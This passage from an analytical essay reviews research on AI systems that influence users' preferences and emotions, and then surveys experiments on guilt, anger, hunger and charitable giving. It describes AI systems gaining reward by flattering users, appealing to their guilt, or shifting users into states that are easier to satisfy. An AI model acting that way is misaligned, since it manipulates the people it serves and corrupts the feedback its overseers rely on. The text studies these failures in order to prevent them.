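*Final reward*, in the last row, scores everything according to the state Bob ends up in. It favors influencing him even if the AI acts only once, because his earlier objection no longer counts.

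The result for real-time reward does not depend on these numbers. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states, and one action moves her permanently from the first to the second. Carroll and colleagues prove that if she can get a higher average reward per step in the second state than in the first, an AI that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will move her, because enough later satisfaction outweighs any objection she has at the time.

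This could be the right answer, because if the influenced Bob really values the content at 100, the AI may have made his life better. But Carroll and colleagues respond that adding the numbers assumes a unit of reward means the same to Bob in both states, which philosophers and economists dispute. Asking natural Bob to state a stronger objection would not help either. If he reported −1,000 instead of −100 to protect himself, influenced Bob could raise his own number in return, and neither would have a reason to stop.

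The other reply is a second story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same about Diana. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no formula based only on the structure of the problem can treat them differently. Someone who thinks the influence is good in only one of them needs a reason from outside the model.

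A model can also count the person's feelings as part of the ordinary state, as BayesAct does, and use a single reward function that depends on them. Carroll and colleagues show that such a function can always be written once someone has chosen an objective, if the state includes enough of the history. The modeler still has to choose the objective, which is the hard part. A modeler who evaluates each step by the person's current feelings has chosen real-time reward, perhaps without noticing.

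### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Several of them judge the AI against an imagined case in which it does nothing.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favors moving her into states that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
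| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change her for the worse |
| Natural shifts reward | Hers in the states she would have passed through without the AI | Can still favor harmful influence, and gives up on improving her views |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI must not alter how her states evolve | Often leaves the AI little to do |
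| Myopic reward | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Misses later harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Hers in one state that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which state that is |
| ParetoUD | Hers in every state she could reach, none of which may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Often allows nothing except inaction |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and concludes that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Existing systems already resemble some of them. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished replies, which can resemble final reward. The person judges a reply after it has affected her, so the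 model can gain by flattering her or sounding authoritative.

Real-time reward can explain why a system might seek to please people in ways they would once have rejected. It can explain why a system might make people miserable only if the reward also mismeasures how they feel. An AI that maximized Dana's own evaluations at each moment would have no reason to mention her sister, because she gets 5 if she leaves calmly and 3 if she stays feeling guilty. But if the system counts her continued chatting as reward, her guilt does not lower that reward.

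Initial reward fails less obviously. It is meant to respect a person's first wishes, but it can lead an AI to change them and leave the person unhappy. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life, valuing it at −10 per step. Since his original self values being a poet, the AI maximizes initial reward by pushing him into it and keeping him there.

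Shortening an AI's planning horizon doesn't reliably prevent influence either. It protects Bob, because the AI gains from influencing him only from the third step onward. It also prevents influence that takes many steps to carry out, because a system that never plans that far ahead cannot learn it. But clickbait pleases readers at first and disillusions them later, so an AI that plans one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Lengthening or shortening the horizon therefore removes some kinds of influence and encourages others.

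Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD give acceptable results for Bob, the poet and the clickbait reader without the designer picking the right cognitive state by hand. But in those three cases and in Diana's, both recommend whatever counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as doing nothing for the clickbait reader, and call this choice somewhat arbitrary. Doing nothing is just as hard to define for a chatbot, since even a plain answer can affect how the user feels.

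ParetoUD is meant to guarantee that no version of the person is harmed. A policy passes the first part of its test if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ if the AI does nothing.

The AI then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats for some states without doing worse for others.

An example in the paper's appendix shows that this guarantee does not fully cover emotions. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This satisfies his original preference and raises his score under it from −1 to 0. But the anxious Charlie, who wants three units and worries about it, rates his situation at −5. An AI following either initial reward or ParetoUD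 would make him anxious, a result that Carroll and colleagues mark as hard to assess.

ParetoUD allows this because each version of Charlie compares drinking two units with drinking one. The anxious Charlie also prefers two. His anxiety is part of his cognitive state, so it lowers his rating of both options equally and doesn't affect the comparison. No version of Charlie compares being anxious with not being anxious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly evaluate a move from one cognitive state to another, and they suggest adding preferences about such moves. This addition seems essential for modeling emotional pressure, because people who object to a guilt appeal often object to being made to feel guilty.

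### Passing moods in learned preferences

The DR-MDP takes its reward functions as given. In practice, AI developers have to estimate them through *reward learning*, from what people choose, say or approve of. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a particular cognitive state as the one the best available reward learning method would produce if developers applied it to her in that state.

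Carroll and colleagues argue that such a method will record more than preferences. It typically treats people as Boltzmann-rational and fully informed, so it attributes everything they do to what they want. Clicking on clickbait counts as preferring clickbait, and eating a donut after resolving not to counts as wanting the donut. A bad chess player appears to be trying to lose. Hunger, moods and the other visceral factors that Loewenstein separated from tastes all end up in the learned reward function, which is why Carroll and colleagues write of cognitive states and not simply of preferences.

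The result can be misleading, as Dana's case shows. As a Boltzmann-rational chooser, she leaves about 88 percent of the time when calm and about 12 percent of the time when guilty. Suppose the assistant makes her feel guilty by mentioning her sister on half of all evenings. She then leaves half the time, and a method that ignores her mood would estimate that leaving and staying are worth the same to her, which is wrong whether she is calm or guilty. If the assistant mentioned her sister every evening, the method would estimate that staying is worth 2 more to her than leaving, and the assistant's own remarks would have produced the evidence that she likes long chats.

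Carroll and colleagues do not think that hunger or a change of belief should generally count as a change in someone's reward function, but they see no scalable way to separate such factors from preferences. One approach is to model people's biases explicitly and correct for them, but the biases are hard to write down, and researchers have proved that behavior alone cannot in general reveal both a person's biases and her goals. The other is to ask people only when they are calm, informed and impartial, but nobody ever fully meets those conditions. They therefore let the modeler decide what counts as a change in reward.

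A drawback of letting θ include beliefs as well as emotions is that telling Dana something new and reminding her of something she knew both count only as changes from one θ to another. The paper suggests handling beliefs separately, for example by judging events as the person would if her beliefs were correct. An AI could then gain nothing by deceiving her. But this safeguard wouldn't cover the reminder, since Dana's beliefs are correct both before and after it.

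### Limits on how a person's state may change

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the DR-MDP and accepts its conclusion that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count. It proposes that the AI should be aligned partly with how the person's evaluations change, instead of treating the change as a complication. This addresses the gap in Charlie's case, where nobody evaluated the change itself. It also makes it unavoidable to ask which changes are legitimate, and a formal model still needs an answer before an AI can act.

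A designer can also give the AI a goal and limit the emotional cost of pursuing it. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, do this for systems that support people with addiction, depression and other conditions. The state includes the user's background, her history with the system and an estimate of her emotions from her words, her tone of voice or what she reports. The reward at each step is

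w₁ × engagement + w₂ × emotional fit − w₃ × (1 if the action is unsafe, otherwise 0),

where emotional fit measures how well the action suits the user's current state. A separate cost function records emotional or ethical violations, and the expected total cost, with later costs discounted, must stay below a cap d. During training, the program estimates the cost of its current policy. Whenever the estimate exceeds d, it increases the penalty on further cost, and whenever the estimate is below d, it relaxes the penalty.

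A cap has an advantage over a simple penalty because extra engagement cannot make up for exceeding it. But this cap applies to an expected total, so a policy that causes 20 units of distress to one user in twenty and none to the others averages 1 unit and satisfies a cap of 1. The designer also has to decide what counts as a violation, and a guilt appeal that upsets nobody very much might not count. Keerthana and Gupta propose a design and leave testing it to future simulations.

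In *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming*, Brännström and Nieves (2026) prohibit particular changes in a person's mental state. Their language for describing actions and their effects, C_MT, has rules of the form "X forbids to cause Y". If X is true of the person's mental state at one step, Y must not be true at the next, whatever the AI does. A program lists the possible sequences of actions and states and discards any that break a rule through direct or indirect effects. If none remain, the program finds no acceptable plan.

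Following a 1996 theory by the psychologist Ira Roseman, the model describes a person's emotion by four judgments: how important the situation is, how attainable her goals seem, who or what is responsible, and how much control she has. Responsibility has four possible values and the others have three each, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 emotional states. Sixteen of these states have names, such as joy, anger and guilt. Anger, for example, combines high importance, low attainability, another person's responsibility and high control.

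Brännström and Nieves then write two sets of rules. The hedonic set is meant to increase positive emotions and reduce negative ones, and one of its rules is that goals must never come to seem less attainable. The utilitarian set allows unpleasant feelings that may be useful later. It allows goals to come to seem less attainable if the situation is important, and it allows the AI to lead the person to see herself as responsible.

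The hedonic rules would stop an AI from moving someone from joy to anger, because anger involves low attainability. But as coded, they would let it move her from joy to guilt. Both emotions have high importance and high attainability in the paper's table. Guilt differs from joy in that the person holds herself responsible and has high control, and no hedonic rule forbids either change when attainability is high. The paper counts an emotion as positive if importance and attainability are both high, so guilt would count as positive. Another rule could forbid the move from joy to guilt, but the protection such a system gives people would still depend on how accurately its table describes their feelings.

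The hedonic rules are too strict in another way. They forbid telling a user that her visa application has failed, because the news makes her goal seem less attainable, even though she needs to know. The utilitarian rules would allow the message if the matter is important to her. Neither set of rules depends on whether a message is true or whether the user already knew it. A ban on making Dana feel guilty would therefore block not only the reminder but also the news that her sister was waiting for her.

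## Laboratory experiments on shifted and mispredicted emotions

In these models, people lose utility when they disappoint others, become aggressive when their expectations are thwarted, and predict what they will want partly from their current mood. Economists and psychologists have tested these assumptions in experiments, mostly with students who play for small sums. Researchers can observe choices directly and pay people to state their beliefs carefully, but they usually have to infer feelings.

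### Promises between strangers

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a trust game once with an anonymous partner. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or go in. If A went in, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. Since A might get nothing in either case, B could take the $14 without A knowing. In some sessions one player could first send the other a written note, and in some sessions staying out paid $7 each. Between 42 and 49 pairs played each version.

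| Payoff from staying out | Who could write | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Notes from B were not binding, but they raised the share of B players who rolled by more than 20 percentage points. To find out whether guilt was the reason, Charness and Dufwenberg asked the players about their beliefs after they had chosen. The A players guessed how many B players had rolled, and the B players guessed the average guess of those A players who had gone in. A guess within five points earned $5. In every version, B players who rolled gave higher guesses than those who did not. Without notes, the averages were 54 and 40 percent respectively, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. With notes from B, they were 73 and 45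 percent.

The guilt formula predicts this pattern but does not easily explain how large the effect of promises was. Of the B players who could write, 48 stated an intention to roll, and 79 percent of them rolled. Among the 43 who did not state one, 33 percent rolled. Yet the promisers' guesses about what A players expected were only 8 points higher than the other group's. By Charness and Dufwenberg's regression, a difference of 8 points would raise the share who roll from 33 percent to roughly 42 percent. The guesses may understate how much promising changed B players' beliefs, because they concerned A players in general and not the one who had read the promise. B players who meant to roll anyway may also have been more willing to promise.

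The notes from A come closest to a guilt appeal, since the person who stood to lose was writing to the person who might feel guilty. The averages that Charness and Dufwenberg report imply that these notes raised B's guesses from 46 to about 58 percent, as a successful appeal should, but B players rolled slightly less often than they did without notes. A dislike of lying would explain why only B's notes made B players more likely to roll, because only B could break a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against this explanation with a regression in which B players who made the same guess were not significantly less likely to roll when A had written than when B had. But the regression covers only 88 people, and its estimates fit a dislike of lying. At a guess of 60 percent, they imply that about 20 percentage points fewer B players rolled when A had written.

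The students might also have kept their promises because an experimenter could see what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind replication meant to remove this pressure. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results, so people seem to keep such promises for internal reasons.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, separated the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectations by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. The new partner did not know about the switch, so a player could face someone who had high expectations because of another player's promise. Players honored their own promises more often than other people's. Vanberg concludes that changed expectations cannot account for the effect of promises and that people care about keeping their word for its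 own sake, a motive the guilt formula does not include.

Expectations still matter after someone has made a promise. In later experiments, researchers varied how confident a promiser could be that the other person was relying on the promise, and this changed how often promisers kept their word. People therefore seem to mind disappointing someone more when they have given that person a reason to hope.

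### Showing people what their partner expects

A correlation between B's guess and B's choice does not show that the guess caused the choice. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. A student who has decided to roll will think that most students roll and that their partners know it. Her guess about what A expects will then be high even if guilt did not affect her decision.

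*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) ruled out this explanation by showing each decision-maker the partner's actual guess. The partners did not know that anyone would pass on their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate, and the decision-makers knew this. If expectations cause guilt, decision-makers who happen to face a hopeful partner should be more generous than those who face a pessimistic one.

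They ran three games:

- In Stockholm, 84 students divided 120 kronor between themselves and a recipient. They gave 24 percent on average, while recipients expected 32 percent. The correlation between the recipient's guess and the gift was −0.08.
- In Bergen, students could send 50 kroner to a partner, who received five times as much and could return some of it. The 88 partners who received money returned 43 percent on average. The correlation with the sender's guess was 0.09.
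- Another 44 pairs in Bergen played Charness and Dufwenberg's game without notes. The B players who rolled had seen an average guess of 42 percent, and those who did not roll had seen one of 46 percent. The correlation was −0.07.

With samples of this size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation in each game lies below the 0.3 found in the original experiment but includes small positive values.

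High expectations might have made some people feel guilty and put others off, so that the two effects canceled out. This is plausible in the trust games, where a reciprocating B sees less kindness in an A who expected to profit. It is less plausible in Stockholm, where the recipients had done nothing to reciprocate. Leaving out the six recipients who guessed that they would get more than half brought the correlation there to −0.01, so resentment of greedy guesses was not hiding an effect. People may also be skeptical of a guess that an experimenter passes on to them, as Cardella (2016) mentions in *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others*.

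A better defense is that a forecast differs from a claim. A recipient who guesses that people will give 40 kronor on average may not feel entitled to that amount, and the giver may sense this. But this defense conflicts with the formula, which treats every expectation alike, whatever its source. The experiments give little support to that assumption. They don't rule out that people feel guilty about expectations they have encouraged, or about those of people close to them. The psychologists on whom Charness and Dufwenberg draw studied guilt between partners in a relationship, while the students in these games were strangers in separate rooms. Dana could feel much more guilt about her sister than a giver would feel about a stranger's guess on a form.

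### Making a partner feel guilty on purpose

Cardella tested whether people use guilt as a tool. 444 undergraduates at the University of Arizona played in pairs. In the main version, one player, A, decided whether to trust the other, B. If A did, B chose between a generous division, with $10 for A and $4 for B, and a selfish one, with $6 for B and X for A, where X was either $0 or $6. A learned X four times out of five and could then show it to B or keep quiet, but could not lie.

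Suppose that A expected $5 and that B's guilt sensitivity is one half. If B learns that X is 0, the selfish choice lets A down by 5 and is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 to B, so B prefers the generous choice, which is worth 4. If B learns that X is 6, the selfish choice does not disappoint A and is worth 6. If B hears nothing and thinks both amounts equally likely, the selfish choice is worth 6 − 1.25 = 4.75. An A who wants to exploit B's guilt should therefore reveal a 0 and hide a 6. B cannot take silence to mean 6, because one A in five does not know X. Even if every informed A followed this strategy, there would be about a 17 percent chance that X was 0 when A stayed silent, assuming the two amounts were equally likely to begin with.

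As the formula predicts, B players were most generous after learning that A would otherwise get nothing, less generous after silence, and least generous after learning that A would get $6 anyway. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.001). But some A players revealed that they would get $6 anyway, which gave B a clear conscience and cost A money on average. They may not have foreseen how B would react, or they may have thought it shabby to hide good news, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

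The B players might have been repaying A's trust instead of avoiding guilt. To check this, Cardella had 66 pairs play a version in which A made no decision to trust, and B players behaved about the same. A harder problem is that someone who cares about A's income, or about whoever is worse off, could be generous without feeling guilt after learning that A would get nothing. Cardella could not rule this out and doubts that any design easily could, because making someone feel guilty about a choice means telling her how much it would hurt the other player. Answers to a questionnaire afterwards were consistent with guilt as a partial motive, but people may report whatever feelings make sense of what they have just done.

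Like Dana in the news version, Cardella's B players receive a true fact that changes both how they might feel and what a decent person has reason to do. The experiment is good evidence that selectively telling people true facts can make them more generous, but weaker evidence that guilt is the reason.

### Provoking an opponent

During a 2006 World Cup match, the Italian footballer Marco Materazzi insulted Zinedine Zidane's sister. Zidane head-butted him, the referee sent Zidane off, and Italy won. Gneezy and Imas (2014), in *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions*, asked whether people deliberately provoke opponents when anger will make those opponents play worse.

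Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy* describes two experiments with male undergraduates, 140 in the first and 120 in the second. Before a contest, a player could anger his opponent by making him stay for 20 minutes of extra work. One contest tested strength by having the men squeeze a device that measured force, and another depended on thinking. Angry men did better in the strength contest and worse in the thinking contest. Players anticipated this, since they chose to anger their opponents more often when anger would hurt performance. The effect disappeared when ten minutes passed after the provocation.

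Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith proved that, with only two players, Ann never gains by making Bob angry, because anger makes him willing to pay to hurt her. In the contest of thought, the provoker did gain, even though the angry man had no bystander to attack instead. The proof assumes that Bob chooses as skillfully when angry as when calm, which was not true in the experiment. The contest of strength fits the model better, because a man who wants to hurt his opponent has another reason to squeeze hard.

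All the players in the experiment were men, and Gneezy and Imas did not ask them whether they had used anger on purpose. The extra work was a real burden as well as an insult, so the provocation was not purely emotional. But it did not change the prizes or the rules of the contest, and players who waited ten minutes still had the work ahead of them. If merely knowing about the work had ruined their concentration, it should still have done so after the wait.

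*Frustration and Anger in the Ultimatum Game* (Aina, Battigalli and Gamba, 2020) tests the frustration formula more directly. One player chooses between a default division and a greedy offer, and the responder can reject the greedy offer at a cost to both. The treatments vary how much the default pays the responder and when she decides. When the default pays more, a responder who counted on it loses more if the greedy offer arrives. Under the *direct-response method*, she sees the offer and then answers it. Under the *strategy method*, she says in advance what she would do if the offer were greedy. In the theory, only an observed, unexpected event can trigger anger, so a responder who answers in advance should not be angry, although she faces the same payoffs.

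The second comparison tests the theory better than the first. A larger default makes the greedy offer more frustrating, but also more unfair and more unkind, so any of the three could explain a higher rejection rate. Changing the method of play does not change the payoffs or the available offers, although a person who sees a greedy offer knows that this particular proposer made it, and a person who answers in advance does not.

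Players could also protect themselves by arranging to cool down. Van Oldeniel and Peter's *Endogenous Cool-off Periods* (2025) is about pauses that players choose. In the frustration model, Bob should want a pause only if he can take it without Ann expecting it, because she makes the fair offer only if she thinks he will answer a greedy one in anger.

### Hunger, craving and hindsight

Researchers can study the hot-cold empathy gap more easily than guilt, because they can find people who are already hungry. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They asked each person to choose, a week ahead, between fruit and an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some people chose right after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers also told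 each person whether the snack would come after lunch or in the late afternoon, which made four groups of 50 people. A week later, they let everyone choose again.

| State when choosing in advance | State when the snack arrived | Unhealthy choices in advance | Unhealthy choices on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 44% | 82% |
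| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | 70% |

When people chose a snack a week in advance, expecting to be hungry when it arrived raised the share of unhealthy choices by about 32 percentage points. Being hungry when they chose also raised it, by about 20 points. If these shares move in proportion to predicted appetite, present hunger accounts for 20 of the combined 52 points, which corresponds to a projection bias α of about 0.4.

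The gap was also about the same size in both directions. Hungry people gave too little weight to being full later, and full people gave too little weight to being hungry later. This supports using a single α for both errors, at least for food. It counts against the idea that only calm people misjudge, since an excited buyer makes the same kind of mistake as an overconfident planner.

The last column of the table shows a different effect that is easy to confuse with the gap. Among people who were not hungry on either day, unhealthy choices rose from 26 percent in advance to 70 percent on the day, although these people had no change of state to mispredict. Read and van Leeuwen attribute the rise to people giving extra weight to immediate pleasure. In their example, a healthy snack is worth 25 at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one is worth 100 at each time. Someone who counts everything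 beyond the present moment at half its value rates the healthy snack at 25 + 100 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 50 = 150 when both are in front of her. In advance, she halves all the values, so the snacks are worth 112.5 and 100. She therefore prefers the healthy snack in advance and the unhealthy one on the day, even though she predicted her feelings correctly.

A researcher who compared only plans with actual choices would therefore overstate the empathy gap. Similarly, if Dana plans at dinner to close the chat at eleven and then stays, she may have underestimated how guilty the assistant could make her feel, or she may like chatting more when the alternative is going to bed right then.

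Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day instead of measuring it, so tiredness in the late afternoon may have contributed to the result. Their estimate of 0.4 also comes from a choice between snacks, and there is no reason to expect it to apply to other states. Still, the participants had been hungry many thousands of times before. If experience alone could teach people to predict their feelings, the gap should have been small.

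Other experiments have found gaps for less familiar states. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. People who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than people who chose afterwards, when they had become curious. In another experiment, people who had never held a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt.

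In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) studied how sexual arousal affected what 35 male students at Berkeley said they would do in various situations. The men rated their agreement that they would always use a condom with a new partner of unknown history at 88 out of 100 when they were not aroused and 69 when they were. The sample is small, and both ratings are forecasts about imagined situations. The experiment therefore shows that arousal changes what men say they would do, but not which answer is closer to what they do.

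Sayette and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing smokers' predictions with their own later choices, which is a cleaner test of misprediction. They asked each smoker to predict how much money he or she would need to put off a cigarette at a later session, while craving one. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette when they made the prediction asked for more money at that session than they had predicted. Those who were already craving one predicted more accurately.

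People also misjudge hot states when they look back. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006), Nordgren and colleagues found that tired people explained past behavior mainly by states such as fatigue, while rested people underestimated the influence of these states and looked for other causes. This happened whether people were judging themselves or someone else, and telling them to correct for their current state did not help. These results support Loewenstein's 1996 proposal that people forget the influence of visceral factors and underestimate it in others.

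The model of projection bias assumes that people are entirely unaware of the bias. The failed correction makes this assumption more reasonable than it looks, because even people who know about the bias may be unable to correct for it in the moment. Dana might therefore benefit more from a timer she sets in advance than from a warning that guilt will distort her judgment.

If an interviewer asked Dana the next morning why she had stayed up, she might say she had enjoyed the conversation. So a company that surveys its users when they are calm could collect sincere answers that understate how much its assistant's remarks affected them. But most of this evidence concerns hunger, fatigue, craving and arousal, and does not establish how well people predict guilt. Guilt depends on a particular person and a particular wrong, and may not follow the same rule.

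### Separating the feeling from the belief

Most ways of producing a feeling in an experiment also give the person new information. A promise shows that the other player now has higher hopes. A revealed 0 shows that a selfish choice would leave the partner with nothing. Extra work imposed by an opponent shows that the opponent is willing to be nasty. If behavior then changes, a model in which only beliefs change can often explain it as well as a model in which the feeling causes the change.

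Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion*, analyzed 20-round prisoner's dilemmas between online workers and computer-controlled partners that the workers believed were human. Mutual cooperation gave each player 5 points and mutual defection gave each 3. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 2. The researchers varied how the partner played and how its animated face reacted. A competitive face showed joy after the partner exploited the player and regret after mutual cooperation. A cooperative face reacted as if the partner cared about the common good.

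The players' reported feelings depended far more on the partner's pattern of expressions than on how it played. When the partner's expressions were cooperative, players took more pleasure in cooperating and less in coming out ahead, even if the partner exploited them. But their decisions depended strongly on how the partner had played. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues conclude that the link between feelings and actions may be looser than some models of decision-making suggest. Someone who wants to detect emotional pressure therefore can't use one to measure the other, since a person can feel worse without choosing differently, or choose differently for reasons that have little to do with how she feels.

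The expressions may still have worked partly by changing players' beliefs. A partner who smiles after exploiting someone gives that person a reason to expect more exploitation, and earlier work by members of the same group had shown that people make such inferences. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues argue that this cannot easily explain the feelings players reported. But an expression is both a sign of intentions and a cause of feelings, so varying only the face does not fully separate the effect of beliefs from that of feelings.

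Experimenters can avoid the problem by inducing an emotion through something unrelated to the task. They might show a disgusting film before a game, or have people write about an event that made them angry. Participants learn nothing about the other player from the film, so any change in how they treat her is unlikely to come from new beliefs about her. The drawback is that most emotions have an object. Dana feels guilty about her sister, so she is inclined to help her sister. Guilt left over from a writing exercise might not incline her to do anything in particular, so a small effect in such an experiment would not show that an appeal to guilt about a particular person is weak.

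Delay is a better design because it can keep both the object and the information the same. In Gneezy and Imas's experiment, a man who waited ten minutes knew as much about the provocation as a man who competed at once, so the difference in their performance is hard to explain without a feeling that fades. People may also think or become distracted during a delay, but it gives them no new facts about the opponent. Of the designs discussed here, delay offers the best evidence for a central assumption of hot-state models, that the same person with the same information can behave differently depending on how recently something aroused her emotions.

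Vanberg's change of partners is equally clever, but it separates a promise from an expectation and doesn't show what people feel when they break a promise. The comparison between answering an offer and answering in advance comes closer to isolating anger. It also reveals a limit of the guilt experiments. Charness and Dufwenberg had every B choose before knowing whether A had gone in, and Ellingsen and colleagues did the same in their third game. Charness and Dufwenberg knew of no case in which this method had produced a treatment effect that was absent when people responded directly. But the method could still hide an effect, and it is better suited to studying the guilt people expect to feel than the guilt they feel on learning that someone has trusted them. Dana's guilt is the second kind, so a weak result in these games is little evidence of whether the remark would keep her awake.

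None of these experiments tests a pure reminder, but Charness and Dufwenberg's game could be adapted to test one. Every B would read at the start what A expected, then be randomly assigned to one of three groups. Just before choosing, the first group would read A's expectation again and the second would read something irrelevant. The experimenters would ask both groups what A expected, to check that the second reading had not changed their beliefs. The third group would also read A's expectation again, but would wait ten minutes before choosing. If the second reading made people more generous only when they chose at once, a model with fixed utilities and correct beliefs could not explain it.

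Attention would remain a rival explanation, because the second reading might work by reminding players of the expectation rather than by making them feel guilty. The experimenters could equalize attention by asking the other players to recall the expectation before choosing, but that would give those players a reminder too.

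## Field evidence from charitable giving and consumer purchases

The students in the guilt experiments had agreed to take part, and most could not leave before choosing. Outside the laboratory, people who expect an appeal can often avoid it. Researchers can learn from this avoidance, because someone who wants to be asked has no reason to stay away.

### A day's warning on the doorknob

*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) applies this idea to a door-to-door fundraiser that approached 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Some solicitors collected for a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for an out-of-state hurricane research center that few residents knew.

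The researchers randomly assigned streets to three treatments. In the first, the solicitor came unannounced. In the second, a flyer left on the doorknob a day ahead gave the hour in which the solicitor would come. In the third, the flyer also had a box to check if the household did not want to be disturbed, and the solicitor skipped households that checked it.

A flyer should lead more households to open the door and more to give if people want to give, because they will try to be at home, but it should reduce both if people want to escape the request. The box lets people avoid the request with almost no effort, so it should reduce giving further if they give to escape an awkward refusal, but make no difference if they give because they want to.

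Without a flyer, about 41 percent of households opened the door, and about 7 percent gave to the hospital and 5 percent to the research center. The table shows, in percentage points, how the flyers changed these shares for the two charities combined.

| | Flyer | Flyer with box |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | −3.9 | −9.7 |
| Gave anything | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Gave $10 or less | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Gave more than $10 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

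Fewer people answered the door after receiving the plain flyer, but giving did not fall. Perhaps keen givers who made sure to be home made up for reluctant givers who avoided the door, or perhaps most of those who avoided it would have refused anyway. The box did reduce giving, and nearly all of the drop was in small gifts, which people are most likely to make just to end the conversation.

The effect on giving is less certain than the effect on opening the door. In the raw data, households offered the box gave to the hospital slightly more often than households without a flyer (7.9 against 6.8 percent). The researchers did not run every treatment in every period, so they compared households that the same solicitor visited on the same day. In that comparison, giving to the hospital fell by 2 percentage points, but the drop was statistically significant only when they combined the two charities.

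DellaVigna and colleagues consider other explanations. If the flyer had made the charity look bad, large gifts should have fallen too. If people liked the charity but disliked talking to strangers, they could have given by mail or online, but only one household did. This argument is weaker for small gifts, since few people would bother to mail $5. People might also give to look generous, but 10 to 12 percent of households checked a box that the solicitor, and possibly the neighbors, could see.

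### The price of saying no

In their model, a household's utility is the money it keeps, plus the value it gets from helping the charity, minus

S × max(0, $10 − the gift).

This last term is the discomfort of giving little or nothing to a solicitor at the door. A household that avoids the solicitor feels none of it.

To estimate the discomfort in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues measured how strongly money affects whether people open the door. They asked other households to complete a short survey for $0, $5 or $10, and announced many of these visits by flyer. Their estimates imply that people who noticed the flyer are about 4 percentage points more likely to open the door for each extra dollar the visit is worth to them. If refusing feels like losing $3.75, they should be 15 points less likely to open it. The researchers estimate that only a third of households noticed and remembered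 the flyer, so the overall drop should be about 5 points, which is close to the actual drop.

They estimate the cost of giving nothing at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research center, though the second figure is only marginally significant. The plain flyer kept people from the door about equally for both charities, so the difference between the two costs must come mainly from the pattern of small gifts. The estimates also depend on how the researchers assume generosity varies between households. Other assumptions give between $2.42 and $5.00 for the hospital.

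Someone who cares nothing for the hospital would not give under pressure of this size, because each dollar given removes only about 38 cents of discomfort. The pressure works on people who care a little. At the estimated values, for example, a household that would give nothing if left alone might give a solicitor about $2.20. The visit would leave it about $3.60 worse off, compared with $3.75 if it refused.

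By these estimates, about half of the donors would rather not have met the solicitor. Averaged over all the households approached, including those where nobody answered, an unannounced visit for the hospital cost the household $1.10 and raised 24 cents after the solicitor's wages. For the research center, the cost was 44 cents and the donations did not cover the wages. A flyer with the box would roughly halve the households' losses. DellaVigna and colleagues predict that the hospital would gain too, because solicitors could skip some doors and reach more households per hour. But their model also predicts that average donations would rise slightly. In the experiment, donations fell by about 30 cents per household when the flyer had a box, though the drop is only marginally significant.

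All these figures measure welfare from the point of view of the person reading the flyer. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge that someone might like giving in the warmth of a personal meeting but dislike the idea when reading about it. Their estimates would then describe only her preferences in the cold state, so calling the visit a loss of $1.10 assumes that those preferences are the right measure of her welfare.

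### Shoppers who take another door

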